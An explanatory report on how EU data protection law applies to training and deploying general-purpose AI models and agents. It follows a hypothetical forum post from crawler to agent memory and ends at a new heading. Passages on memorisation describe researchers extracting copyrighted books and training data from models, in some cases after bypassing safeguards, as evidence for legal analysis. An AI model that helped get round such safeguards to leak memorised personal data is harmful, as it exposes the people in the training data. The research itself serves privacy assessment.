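# Can data protection principles constrain general-purpose AI models and agents?

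## What does data protection law require, and where do AI models use personal data?

Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about people. The main such law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became law in 2016 and enforceable in May 2018. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) traces its ideas to the "fair information practices" that the United States set out in the 1970s and applied mainly to its own government. Europe extended them to business, and the EU wrote them into a Data Protection Directive in 1995. Few companies complied, because the fines were small. The GDPR kept much of the Directive and added far larger penalties.

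European lawyers distinguish privacy, which protects a person's private life, from data protection, which concerns whether others use personal data fairly and with due process. Data protection also applies to information that anyone can read, such as a comment on a public web forum.

Developers train general-purpose AI models on broad data, much of it copied from the public web, and people use these models for many tasks that the developer never specified. Agents are systems in which such a model plans steps, uses tools and accounts, and acts towards a goal. The GDPR has no special rules for either, and it is an open question whether its general rules change what developers build.

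### Personal data and who answers for them

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if it doesn't include a name. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), explains that information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. The EU's national data protection authorities agree on common interpretations through the EDPB. Under the draft, a person is identifiable if somebody, with means they are reasonably likely to use, could distinguish that person from others and treat them differently.

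The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts are personal data for the hospital because it can tell whose records they are. Whether they are also personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients.

The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, and it carries most of the duties. A processor acts on a controller's behalf, as a cloud company does when it stores a retailer's customer files. "Processing" means almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing, consulting and deleting them. The regulation also binds companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

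### Principles, legal bases and rights

Article 5 contains seven principles:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal ground, treat people fairly and tell them what is going on.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specified purposes and do not reuse them for incompatible ones.
- Data minimisation: use no more data than the purpose needs.
- Accuracy: keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
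- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs.
- Integrity and confidentiality: protect data against misuse, loss and damage.
- Accountability: be able to demonstrate compliance with all of the above.

Every use of personal data also needs one of six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life or other vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, an organisation must have a real interest, need to use the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against people's rights. Companies that gather data from the web usually rely on this basis because they have no relationship with the people concerned and no practical way to ask for their consent.

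Stricter rules apply to special category data, which include data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits using such data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data. There is no general exception for commercial interests, so a developer with a sound legitimate-interests case for using ordinary forum posts still needs one of these exceptions to use a post about an illness.

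People have the right to obtain a copy of their data from the controller, have errors corrected, demand erasure and object to the processing. The controller normally has one month to respond, and can take two more for complex requests. A person demanding erasure needs a ground, for instance that the controller no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully, and the claim can still fail on freedom of expression grounds. If someone objects to processing based on legitimate interests, the controller must stop or demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the controller can show that it cannot tell which data belong to the person asking, the rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply until that person supplies enough information to identify the data.

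Before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In it, the controller describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and lists the measures to address them. If the risk would remain high without such measures, the controller must consult its data protection authority before the processing starts.

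### Who enforces the rules

Each EU country has at least one independent authority, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) or Italy's Garante. Authorities can demand information, enter premises and inspect data. They can also issue warnings and reprimands, order a company to change its processing or erase data, ban the processing temporarily or permanently, and impose fines. The legal commentary *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)* puts the maximum fine for breaching the Article 5 principles at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €2 billion.

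A data protection authority can normally act only in its own country. When a company with an EU establishment processes data across borders, one lead authority takes charge under the "one-stop-shop" system. The lead is the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment, so where a developer locates its European office helps determine who supervises it. The main establishment is usually the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about data and has the power to carry them out. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead does not accept the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB. Other authorities may still handle a matter that affects only their own country, unless the lead takes it over. A company with no EU establishment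 has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it on its own territory.

Some of this law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the Commission's proposal to loosen the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They kept the idea of a new article that would expressly let developers rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The amendments are not yet law. The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

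### One forum post, from crawler to agent

Suppose that in 2011 a woman called Hanna posts on a public gardening forum as "rosebed71". She asks which tools suit someone who has lost feeling in her fingertips through diabetes. She mentions that she teaches at the only primary school in her town, which she names, and leaves a phone number for anyone selling second-hand secateurs. She never gives her name, but a colleague would recognise her at once.

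A developer, or a firm it hires, sends out a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026, distinguish targeted scraping from untargeted scraping, in which the crawler follows every link it discovers. A controller that gives the crawler looser instructions is likely to know less about the personal data it has gathered.

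Collection raises the questions of who the controller is, what its legal basis is and what it must tell Hanna. A firm that scrapes on the developer's documented instructions may be only a processor. If the developer uses a dataset that someone else scraped, each is in principle responsible for its own part. Posting in public does not count as Hanna's consent, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

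She will probably never hear about any of it. In an example from the EDPB draft that is close to her case, a developer gathers posts up to 20 years old, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people. Writing to them all would take disproportionate effort, so the developer may lawfully publish a notice on its website instead. That notice is of little use to someone who has no reason to look for it.

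The developer next filters the data, using software to remove page code, duplicates and low-quality text. The legal question at this stage is which personal data the developer can do without, under the principle of data minimisation. The EDPB recommends filters that recognise data by their format, which would catch Hanna's phone number but miss her diabetes, because that special category data appears in an ordinary sentence. The EDPB accepts that some data of this kind will get through despite precautions, and expects the controller to delete them as soon as it identifies them. Deletion is still fairly easy at this stage, because the post is text in a file that staff can search, correct or erase.

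Pretraining changes that. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next word fragment in the collected text, repeatedly adjusting the network's numerical parameters to improve its predictions. The result is a very large set of numbers rather than an archive of posts, although a model can reproduce some passages from its training data, which is known as memorisation. In September 2024, when the national authorities had no common position, Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB whether a model itself contains personal data. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data do not always count as anonymous and that authorities must judge case by case. Purpose limitation is also difficult to apply, because the developer of a general-purpose model has often not decided what the model is for. Hanna's right to erasure becomes much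 harder to honour too. The EDPB concedes in its 2026 scraping draft that, with current techniques, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model".

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to make the model follow instructions or do a particular job. The developer might use its customers' conversations with a chatbot. It collected those conversations to answer the customers, so training on them may be a new purpose. If so, the developer must check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the customers have consented or a specific law allows the reuse. The developer must consider the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards.

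Or a different company might tune the finished model on patients' forum posts, including Hanna's, to make a health assistant. If the model still contains personal data, that company also becomes a controller when it deploys the model. Under the EDPB opinion, authorities should consider whether the company checked that the original developer had not trained the model unlawfully. Smaller datasets can also bring stricter duties. If a developer tunes a model on two years of discussion among 5,000 people and holds their names and email addresses, the EDPB expects it to inform each of them individually.

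When a user asks the assistant about the teacher in Hanna's town, the answer might repeat Hanna's post, mix it with other material or be wrong. The EDPB is particularly concerned about models connected to web search, which could identify people who meant to speak anonymously. Where a developer expects its model to produce personal data, the EDPB applies the accuracy principle to the model's outputs as well as its training data. If Hanna complains, the quickest remedy is an output filter, which blocks the answer without changing the model. Unlearning would change the model so that it behaves as if her post had never been in the training data.

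The last copy is in an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. A parent asks an agent to help organise a school fair. The agent finds the old thread, matches it to the school's staff page and stores the line "Hanna K., teacher, diabetic". This copy is technically much easier to delete than the one in the model, since someone can open the note and remove it. It is harder to determine who is responsible for it. The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity, and this exemption may well cover the parent. It does not obviously cover the company that runs the agent, which may have decided what the agent stores and for how long. The storage limitation principle is also relevant, since nobody needs the note once the fair is over. If a recruiter's agent had found the thread and rejected Hanna for a job with no human involved, she could invoke a separate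 right not to be subject to wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

### When a legal duty becomes a real constraint

The GDPR can apply at each of these stages without changing anything. A rule is a meaningful constraint only if it causes the developer to make a lasting change to the data, the model or its release, rather than just to the wording of a notice.

Cause is usually the hardest to establish. The evidence is good when an authority orders a change, or when a company changes its plans days after an inquiry opens and cites the inquiry as its reason. It is weaker when engineering or copyright law also provides a reason for the change. For example, the EDPB draft describes removing duplicate text both as a safeguard against memorisation and as a routine part of cleaning scraped data, so a developer may have done it only to improve quality.

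When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, companies bombarded their users with new privacy policies, but the substantial work, as Hoofnagle and colleagues describe it, went on "under the hood" in audits of data and suppliers. Notices have some value, because Hanna cannot object to something she has never heard of. But a notice by itself fails the test, and an opt-out form passes only if objecting actually removes posts from the training set.

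Duration matters because a pause can look dramatic but have no lasting effect. Suppose a company suspends its chatbot in one country and brings it back a month later with a longer privacy policy but the same model and data. The suspension burdened the company without changing the model.

Fines are the easiest outcome to count, but they are an incomplete measure of enforcement. Under Article 58, an authority may fine a company "in addition to, or instead of" using its other powers. It can fine a company for past conduct and leave the model on sale, or ban the processing without a fine. The size of a fine also means little without knowing what the company stood to gain. Hoofnagle and colleagues note that, before the GDPR, large data companies often faced fines below a junior engineer's annual pay. In 2017, France's authority fined Facebook €150,000, the most it then could. They expected the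 GDPR's penalties to stop executives from treating privacy violations like parking tickets. That may be right, but a firm that expects to earn more from a model than it would pay in fines can still treat them as a business expense. Hoofnagle and colleagues also point out that talks with regulators are a routine part of compliance in Europe. A count of fines would miss a developer's decision to drop a data source after such a talk.

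## Does a trained model contain personal data?

The GDPR covers the text that a developer trains on and any answer that a chatbot gives about an identifiable person. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers the trained model, which is a file of numbers that a company can copy, sell or publish for anyone to download. If that file contains personal data, the GDPR still applies when the file is copied, sold or published. If it contains none, the GDPR stops applying when training ends and applies again only when somebody uses the model.

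| | If the model contains personal data | If it contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Storing, sharing or downloading the model | Is processing and needs a legal basis | Falls outside the GDPR |
| Rights of access, correction and erasure | Extend to the model | Extend only to training data, prompts and answers |
| Unlawful training | Can make later use of the model unlawful | Does not affect later use |
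| Answers about identifiable people | The GDPR applies | The GDPR applies |

Developers have a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB accepted that a company could keep operating a model it had trained unlawfully if it had since anonymised the model and could show that running it involved no personal data. An authority could still fine the company for the training, but would find it much harder to justify action against the model itself.

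### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. It begins with how a model handles text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each token with a number. In the paper's example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop.

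During training, the model learns how likely each token is to appear in a given context. It may learn that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", German for "effort"). The authority regards this as a pattern in the German language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller. The model has no entry for her name. Its parameters, also called weights, hold only general patterns from the training data as a whole.

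The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The authority observes that each of these points to a particular person or to something that person owns, whereas a token does not. On this reasoning, nothing in the weights "relates" to Mia Müller, so it doesn't matter how easily someone could identify her. The authority also rejects a comparison with encryption, because the right key restores an encrypted text exactly, while no key restores the whole training set from a model.

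The argument from tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, since no single byte in it relates to Mia Müller. The information lies in the order of the bytes, and a model that reliably reproduces that order has kept the information in some form. Information can also remain personal data when the original cannot be recovered exactly. A compressed photograph, for example, permanently loses detail but still shows a recognisable person.

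The authority has a stronger reply to evidence of extraction, meaning the recovery of training data from a model. Under the case law, data are personal only if somebody could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost or labour. The authority doubts that extraction meets this standard. A model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and ruling that out requires the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. The authority cites a 2023 experiment whose queries cost only $200, but objects that this figure excludes the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. It adds that deliberately defeating a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

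Under the Hamburg position, companies still need a legal basis for training on personal data and must handle requests to correct or erase a chatbot's output. The authority also advises them to install filters against extraction. But a company could keep a copy of a model on its own server without any data protection duties, and a person whom a chatbot described wrongly could demand a correction to the answer but not to the model. Denmark's authority had reached a similar view in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

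### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB rejected any such general rule in December 2024. In its view, information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one that a developer tunes on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it. For a model with no such purpose, an authority must examine two likelihoods:

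- that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- that a query would produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for them.

Both must be insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but it tells authorities to consider the training data (including how unusual individual records are), the model and training method, how the developer releases the model, other information that someone might combine with it, the cost and time involved, and the technology available. An internal model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download.

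Output filters help with only half of this test. They can make a query less likely to return personal data, but anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter. The EDPB gives more credit to steps taken before and during training: choosing sources carefully, removing irrelevant personal data, and using methods such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit how much any one record can influence the result.

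A developer that claims its model contains no personal data has to prove it. The EDPB wants authorities to look for records of the measures taken for each data source, including web addresses, and for any impact assessment or the reasons for not doing one. The documentation should also include the ratio of training data to parameters, estimates of the likelihood of re-identification, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm from these documents that the developer's measures worked, it may find that the developer breached the accountability principle.

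Very few general-purpose models could pass the EDPB's test. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) points out that a chatbot asked for the head of Switzerland's data protection authority will name him. A model that has learned this from its training data holds information about at least one identifiable person, and the test makes no exception for public figures. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI, 2025) stated that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. This differs from Hamburg's view of the facts, though the BfDI did not expressly reject Hamburg's legal conclusion.

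VISCHER itself takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that brings out the data. A tool that only sorts invoices might then involve no personal data from training, even if it uses the same model as a chatbot that answers questions about people. This approach works well for a company running a fixed application, but less well for a developer that releases a model for any use, because the developer cannot know which prompts people will enter.

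### How researchers measure memorisation

Deciding whether a likelihood is insignificant partly requires measuring it. Researchers compare a model's output with passages they know are in its training data. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, they can also multiply the probabilities of a passage's tokens to find the chance, *q*, that one query returns the whole passage. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99%, *q* is about 60%. At 90% per token it is about 0.5%, and at 50% it is roughly one in a quadrillion.

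People can ask more than once, however. If the queries are independent, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in *n* queries is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 0.001, a single query will almost certainly fail to return the passage, but 1,000 queries have about a 63% chance of returning it and 3,000 have about a 95% chance. If *q* is one in a billion, a million queries have only a 0.1% chance.

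Two competent testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. At *q* = 0.001, a tester who asked for each passage once would probably find nothing, while one who asked a few thousand times would probably find the passage. The legal test does not specify *n*, which could be the number of questions one curious neighbour would ask or the number all users ask between them. The EDPB includes accidental disclosure in its test, which points towards the larger number for a public chatbot.

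The length of the passage matters too. Hamburg's concern about coincidence is weak for long passages, because a model will not produce 50 particular tokens of unusual prose by luck. The concern is stronger for short facts. A model that guesses that a man of 75 takes blood-pressure tablets will often be right without having seen anything about him. Giving Hanna's phone number correctly would be good evidence that a model had memorised her post, and much stronger evidence than a correct guess about her diabetes. Either answer could still be personal data, since the EDPB counts inaccurate statements about a person as well as accurate ones.

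Some of the highest memorisation rates measured so far are for famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely models that anyone can download are to reproduce passages from books. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token excerpt. But even the largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study.

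In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the same book from four commercial models with their companies' safeguards in place. They recovered 76.8% of it, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. After bypassing safeguards on the other two, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The settings differed between models, so the figures should not be used to rank them, and newer models have since replaced all four.

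These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model keeps only general patterns. They are weaker evidence about Hanna's post, because the web holds many copies of Harry Potter and many quotations from it, and models memorise repeated text far more readily than text that appears once. Her post may have appeared once, or a dozen archive sites may have copied it. Even a model that rarely returns personal data on average can return a few people's data easily, and the EDPB's test protects each of them. A good test result after unlearning is not conclusive either, since Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that small changes to a model's parameters could bring back material it had apparently lost.

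### Identifiable to whom?

Information in a model, like the hospital's patient records, might be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this possibility in September 2025, in a case unrelated to AI.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes replacing the commenters' identities. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the dispute became EDPS v SRB.

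According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, but that coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If a recipient has no realistic way of finding out who the people are, the data may be anonymous in that recipient's hands. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell the people who commented about the recipient, Deloitte, because its duty to inform them depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments.

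This ruling offers some reassurance to developers and their customers. It weakens any suggestion that a model must have the same legal status for everyone who holds it. A model might contain personal data for a developer that still has the training set to compare it with, but none for a hospital that runs it in a closed system. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (Data Protection Report, 2025) called the ruling a welcome confirmation for innovative uses of data, including AI training.

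The Deloitte case gives less support for treating a model as anonymous when the public can use it. Deloitte received comments marked with codes instead of names, and had no list linking the codes to the people who wrote them. A passage that a model has memorised often includes the person's name, in which case the reader needs no list. Hanna's post does not name her, but her school's staff page does, and anyone can open it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot tell who will have them or what else those people know.

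The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Hamburg's general rule. Hamburg reached that rule without considering who has the model and what they could do with it, whereas the CJEU held that identifiability depends on the circumstances. If a model can return Hanna's own account of living with numb fingers, it is also difficult to argue that the passage relates to nobody. The CJEU's interpretation stands unless the Digital Omnibus changes the definition of personal data.

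### Two copyright courts on what a model holds

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered the similar copyright question of whether a model holds copies of works in its training data.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and output them largely verbatim in response to simple queries. The court ruled for GEMA. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held both memorisation within the model and delivery of the lyrics to a user to be acts of reproduction. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the lyrics existed in the model only as probabilities spread across many parameters, but the form of storage did not matter because the model could reproduce them in recognisable form.

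This contradicts nearly every point of Hamburg's argument from tokens, though in a different branch of law. The memorisation was also unusually strong. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage that describes the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%". With probabilities that high, a single query can easily return several lines.

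A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that the model's weights had never contained or stored an infringing copy. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. Hamburg had described language models in much the same way.

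The two judgments conflict less than these statements suggest. Faegre Drinker (2025) points out that Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" under British law because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The London court therefore did not have to decide whether the model had memorised pictures, whereas a dispute about memorised lyrics was central to the Munich case. In the trade mark part of the London case, the judge also found that early versions of Stable Diffusion had frequently generated watermarks after training on watermarked pictures, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. One would expect a model to memorise a watermark that appears on a great many training pictures.

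Neither judgment has settled the question. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal concerns whether an "infringing copy" requires an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reported when the High Court gave permission, so it may not change the finding about storage.

The same Munich chamber ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard part of the original. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the Munich court misread how machine learning works and wrongly labelled memorisation as reproduction.

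The CJEU could settle the copyright question in Like Company v Google, its first case on generative AI, but it may well decline to. A Hungarian publisher brought the case over Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser recommended on 3 November that the court treat the questions about training as inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

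Even a clear copyright ruling would not decide how data protection law applies. Copyright protects the expression in a work, while data protection covers information about a person in any wording. A model that retains no sentence of Hanna's post might still connect her school with a diabetic teacher, and so could still hold personal data about her. A model that reproduces a song about nobody in particular may hold a copy of the song but no personal data.

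The courts' reasoning does apply here on one point, whether information can survive as probabilities spread across a network. The Munich court's answer is more persuasive because it rests on what the models could reproduce. On the same evidence, a large general-purpose model almost certainly contains personal data about some of the people in its training set, mostly those whose information appears repeatedly on the web. Neither Hanna nor an authority can easily find out whether she is one of them. Under the EDPB's approach they do not have to, because a developer that calls its model anonymous must show that the risk to her is insignificant.

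## What legal basis is there for training on people's data?

Developers that scrape the web rely on legitimate interests mainly because they have no practical way to ask for consent. Consent has to be specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Even asking the author of every page would not be enough, because many pages describe someone else. If a colleague had written the forum post about Hanna's diabetes, the colleague could not have consented on her behalf. And even if a developer got everyone's consent, people could withdraw it after training, when nobody can reliably remove their data from the model.

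A social media platform is better placed to ask for consent, since it knows its users and could ask them the next time they open the app. Presumably it prefers not to because many would refuse or close the window without answering. The EDPB pointed out in its 2024 opinion on AI models that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases, so a company can rely on legitimate interests without first seeking consent. To do so, it must pass a three-step test and document how it did.

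### Interest and necessity

The first step is easy to pass and requires the interest to be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. A commercial interest can qualify, and the EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud. A developer that said only that it wanted to "advance AI" would probably fail because that is too vague. The EDPB says authorities may consider breaches of intellectual property law when they assess lawfulness, so losing a copyright case like the one in Munich could also weaken a developer's data protection position.

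At the second step, the developer must show that using the personal data serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would do. If a model that involves no personal data could achieve the same purpose, using personal data is unnecessary. But the EDPB considers only alternatives that would work "just as effectively". Developers can nearly always argue that a chatbot trained without any text about real people would be a worse product, because it would have little information about politics, history or sport. The EDPB's main check on this argument is that authorities should look closely at how much personal data the developer uses and whether that amount is proportionate.

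The answer may differ between scraped pages and posts on a company's own platform. The EDPB says the alternatives available to a company can depend on whether it has a direct relationship with the people whose data it uses. A platform could ask its users and train only on posts from those who agree. A developer that scrapes forums cannot do that, but it can replace names and phone numbers before training. The EDPB says such measures can help show that the processing is necessary, even if they don't make the data anonymous.

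### Weighing the developer's interest against people's rights

Most of the argument is about the third step, in which the developer's interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB tells authorities to consider how revealing the data are, how much data there is about each person and in total, whether the people include children or other vulnerable groups, and how the processing could affect everyone in the data. Location and financial data can weigh heavily even though they are not special category data. The EDPB also worries that indiscriminate scraping may make people feel watched and discourage them from speaking freely. Benefits from the model, such as easier access to education, count in the developer's favor.

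Much then depends on what people could reasonably expect when the company collected their data. Relevant facts include whether the data were public, what the website was for, which privacy settings it offered, whether the person had any link to the company, and whether they knew the data were online. A line in a privacy policy is not enough to create an expectation. The EDPB also cites a 2023 ruling in which the CJEU doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could override its users' interests, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it.

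Hanna could hardly have expected in 2011 that an AI developer would train a model on her question about secateurs. She had no dealings with the developer and may have forgotten the post. Someone who posted on Facebook that year did have a relationship with the company that now wants the data, but had no more reason than Hanna to foresee this use. For old posts of either kind, a developer will usually need mitigating measures to pass the balancing test.

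These safeguards go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so deleting data that the minimisation principle obliges a company to delete does not count as one. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, leaving a reasonable time between collection and training so that people can exercise their rights, and granting erasure even when a person lacks the usual legal grounds. It also suggests letting people opt out unconditionally before processing begins. This goes further than the ordinary right to object, where people must give reasons relating to their own situation and the company can sometimes refuse.

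An opt-out is much more useful on a platform than on the open web, because a platform can email its users and link each objection to an account. A scraper can publish a form, but Hanna would have to hear of the developer, guess that it had copied the forum, and prove that she was rosebed71. A waiting period would not help her either if she did not know it had started. Fake names and numbers would protect her without any action on her part, but not completely, because the post mentions the only primary school in a named town. Scraping is therefore harder to justify at this step. However, a platform may hold fifteen years of posts by the same person, which weakens its own case.

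### The Cologne judgment on Meta's users

A German court applied the test to Meta in May 2025. Meta had postponed its plans in 2024 after regulators objected, but in April 2025 it announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram from 27 May. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent ban. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. It also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

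The court readily accepted Meta's interest as legitimate. Meta had described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help plan holidays and draft texts, all adapted to regional customs, and the company wanted to start at once.

The consumer association argued that the processing was not necessary because Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to show a need for every item of data. The court replied that the EDPB had accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for AI training, and that a condition nobody could meet would make this acceptance meaningless. It found no sufficiently reliable alternative, at least within an urgent procedure, and counted it in Meta's favour that the company had removed some identifying details from the data. It also rejected web scraping as an alternative because Meta's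 safeguards for its users would not work there, so scraping would intrude considerably more on people's rights.

On the balance, the court divided the data into three groups.

- Posts that users wrote about themselves from 26 June 2024, the date on which Meta had originally planned to start training. Meta had announced the plan publicly, so these users had to reckon with it.
- Older posts by users about themselves. The court found no reasonable expectation here, because for a long time most people had not heard of AI training. But these users could make their posts private or object, and they had about six weeks to do so after Meta began informing them. The court considered this an effective remedy.
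- Information about other people in users' posts. Someone whose friend has posted about them cannot object on the friend's behalf, and accounts belonging to institutions such as schools could not object at all. The court still allowed the training, partly because the information was already public and a model was unlikely to reproduce a fact that appeared only once.

The court's treatment of people in other users' posts is the weakest part of this reasoning. The court relied on the opt-out to justify training on older posts, yet it also ruled against people who had no opt-out. It conceded that data could be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent, but was partly reassured by Meta's statement that it would leave deleted data out of later training, so that the information would gradually fade. It also gave weight to the EU's ambition, stated in the recitals of its AI Act, to lead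 the world in trustworthy AI, though that ambition is little evidence that a particular company needs a particular photograph of somebody else's child.

The judgment favours developers but is limited in scope. Because the procedure was urgent, the court needed only to find Meta's factual account more likely than not, and it could not refer questions to the CJEU. It ruled only on public posts, because the association had dropped the issue of conversations with Meta's AI. According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), the judgment is final, so the association could not appeal it. A court hearing a full case could still decide differently.

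Lawyers disagree about the quality of the dismissal. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, finds it convincing. The law professor Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, criticises both the reasoning and the procedure, relying partly on two people who attended the hearing, one of them from the claimant's side. The court treated a Meta product director's statements as sworn evidence, although the attendees say these did not meet the formal requirements. Pesch accepts that the court could lawfully have considered informal statements, but objects to how much it trusted them.

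A more serious objection is that the court used a regulator's decision to wait as evidence that Meta's safeguards were good enough. The night before the hearing, Ireland's DPC, Meta's lead authority, published a one-page statement that Meta had made significant improvements. The statement cited no provision of the GDPR, yet the judges reportedly said that they would probably have to follow the DPC's assessment. The DPC had chosen not to prohibit the training for the time being, without approving it, and had told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards worked.

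The Hamburg authority had argued in 2024 that language models store no personal data, but Pesch reports that its head abandoned this view at the hearing and announced urgent proceedings to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped that plan after the judgment, in the interest of a consistent European position. According to the written judgment, he agreed with the court that legitimate interests could in principle support the training, but he would have dated users' expectations from May 2025 instead of June 2024.

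A Dutch foundation, SOMI, brought a second case before the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein. In August 2025, when Meta had been training on the posts for more than two months, the court dismissed the case as not urgent enough. It did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

The Cologne judgment gives only limited support for training on scraped data. The court suggested that people who published on the open web might have had to expect scraping for AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it left the point undecided. Hanna's post was published eleven years before that date. The court also refused to treat the AI industry's habit of taking whatever it finds online as proof of what people expect. A scraper would also lack the direct notice and account-based opt-out that helped Meta.

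### Special category data that nobody went looking for

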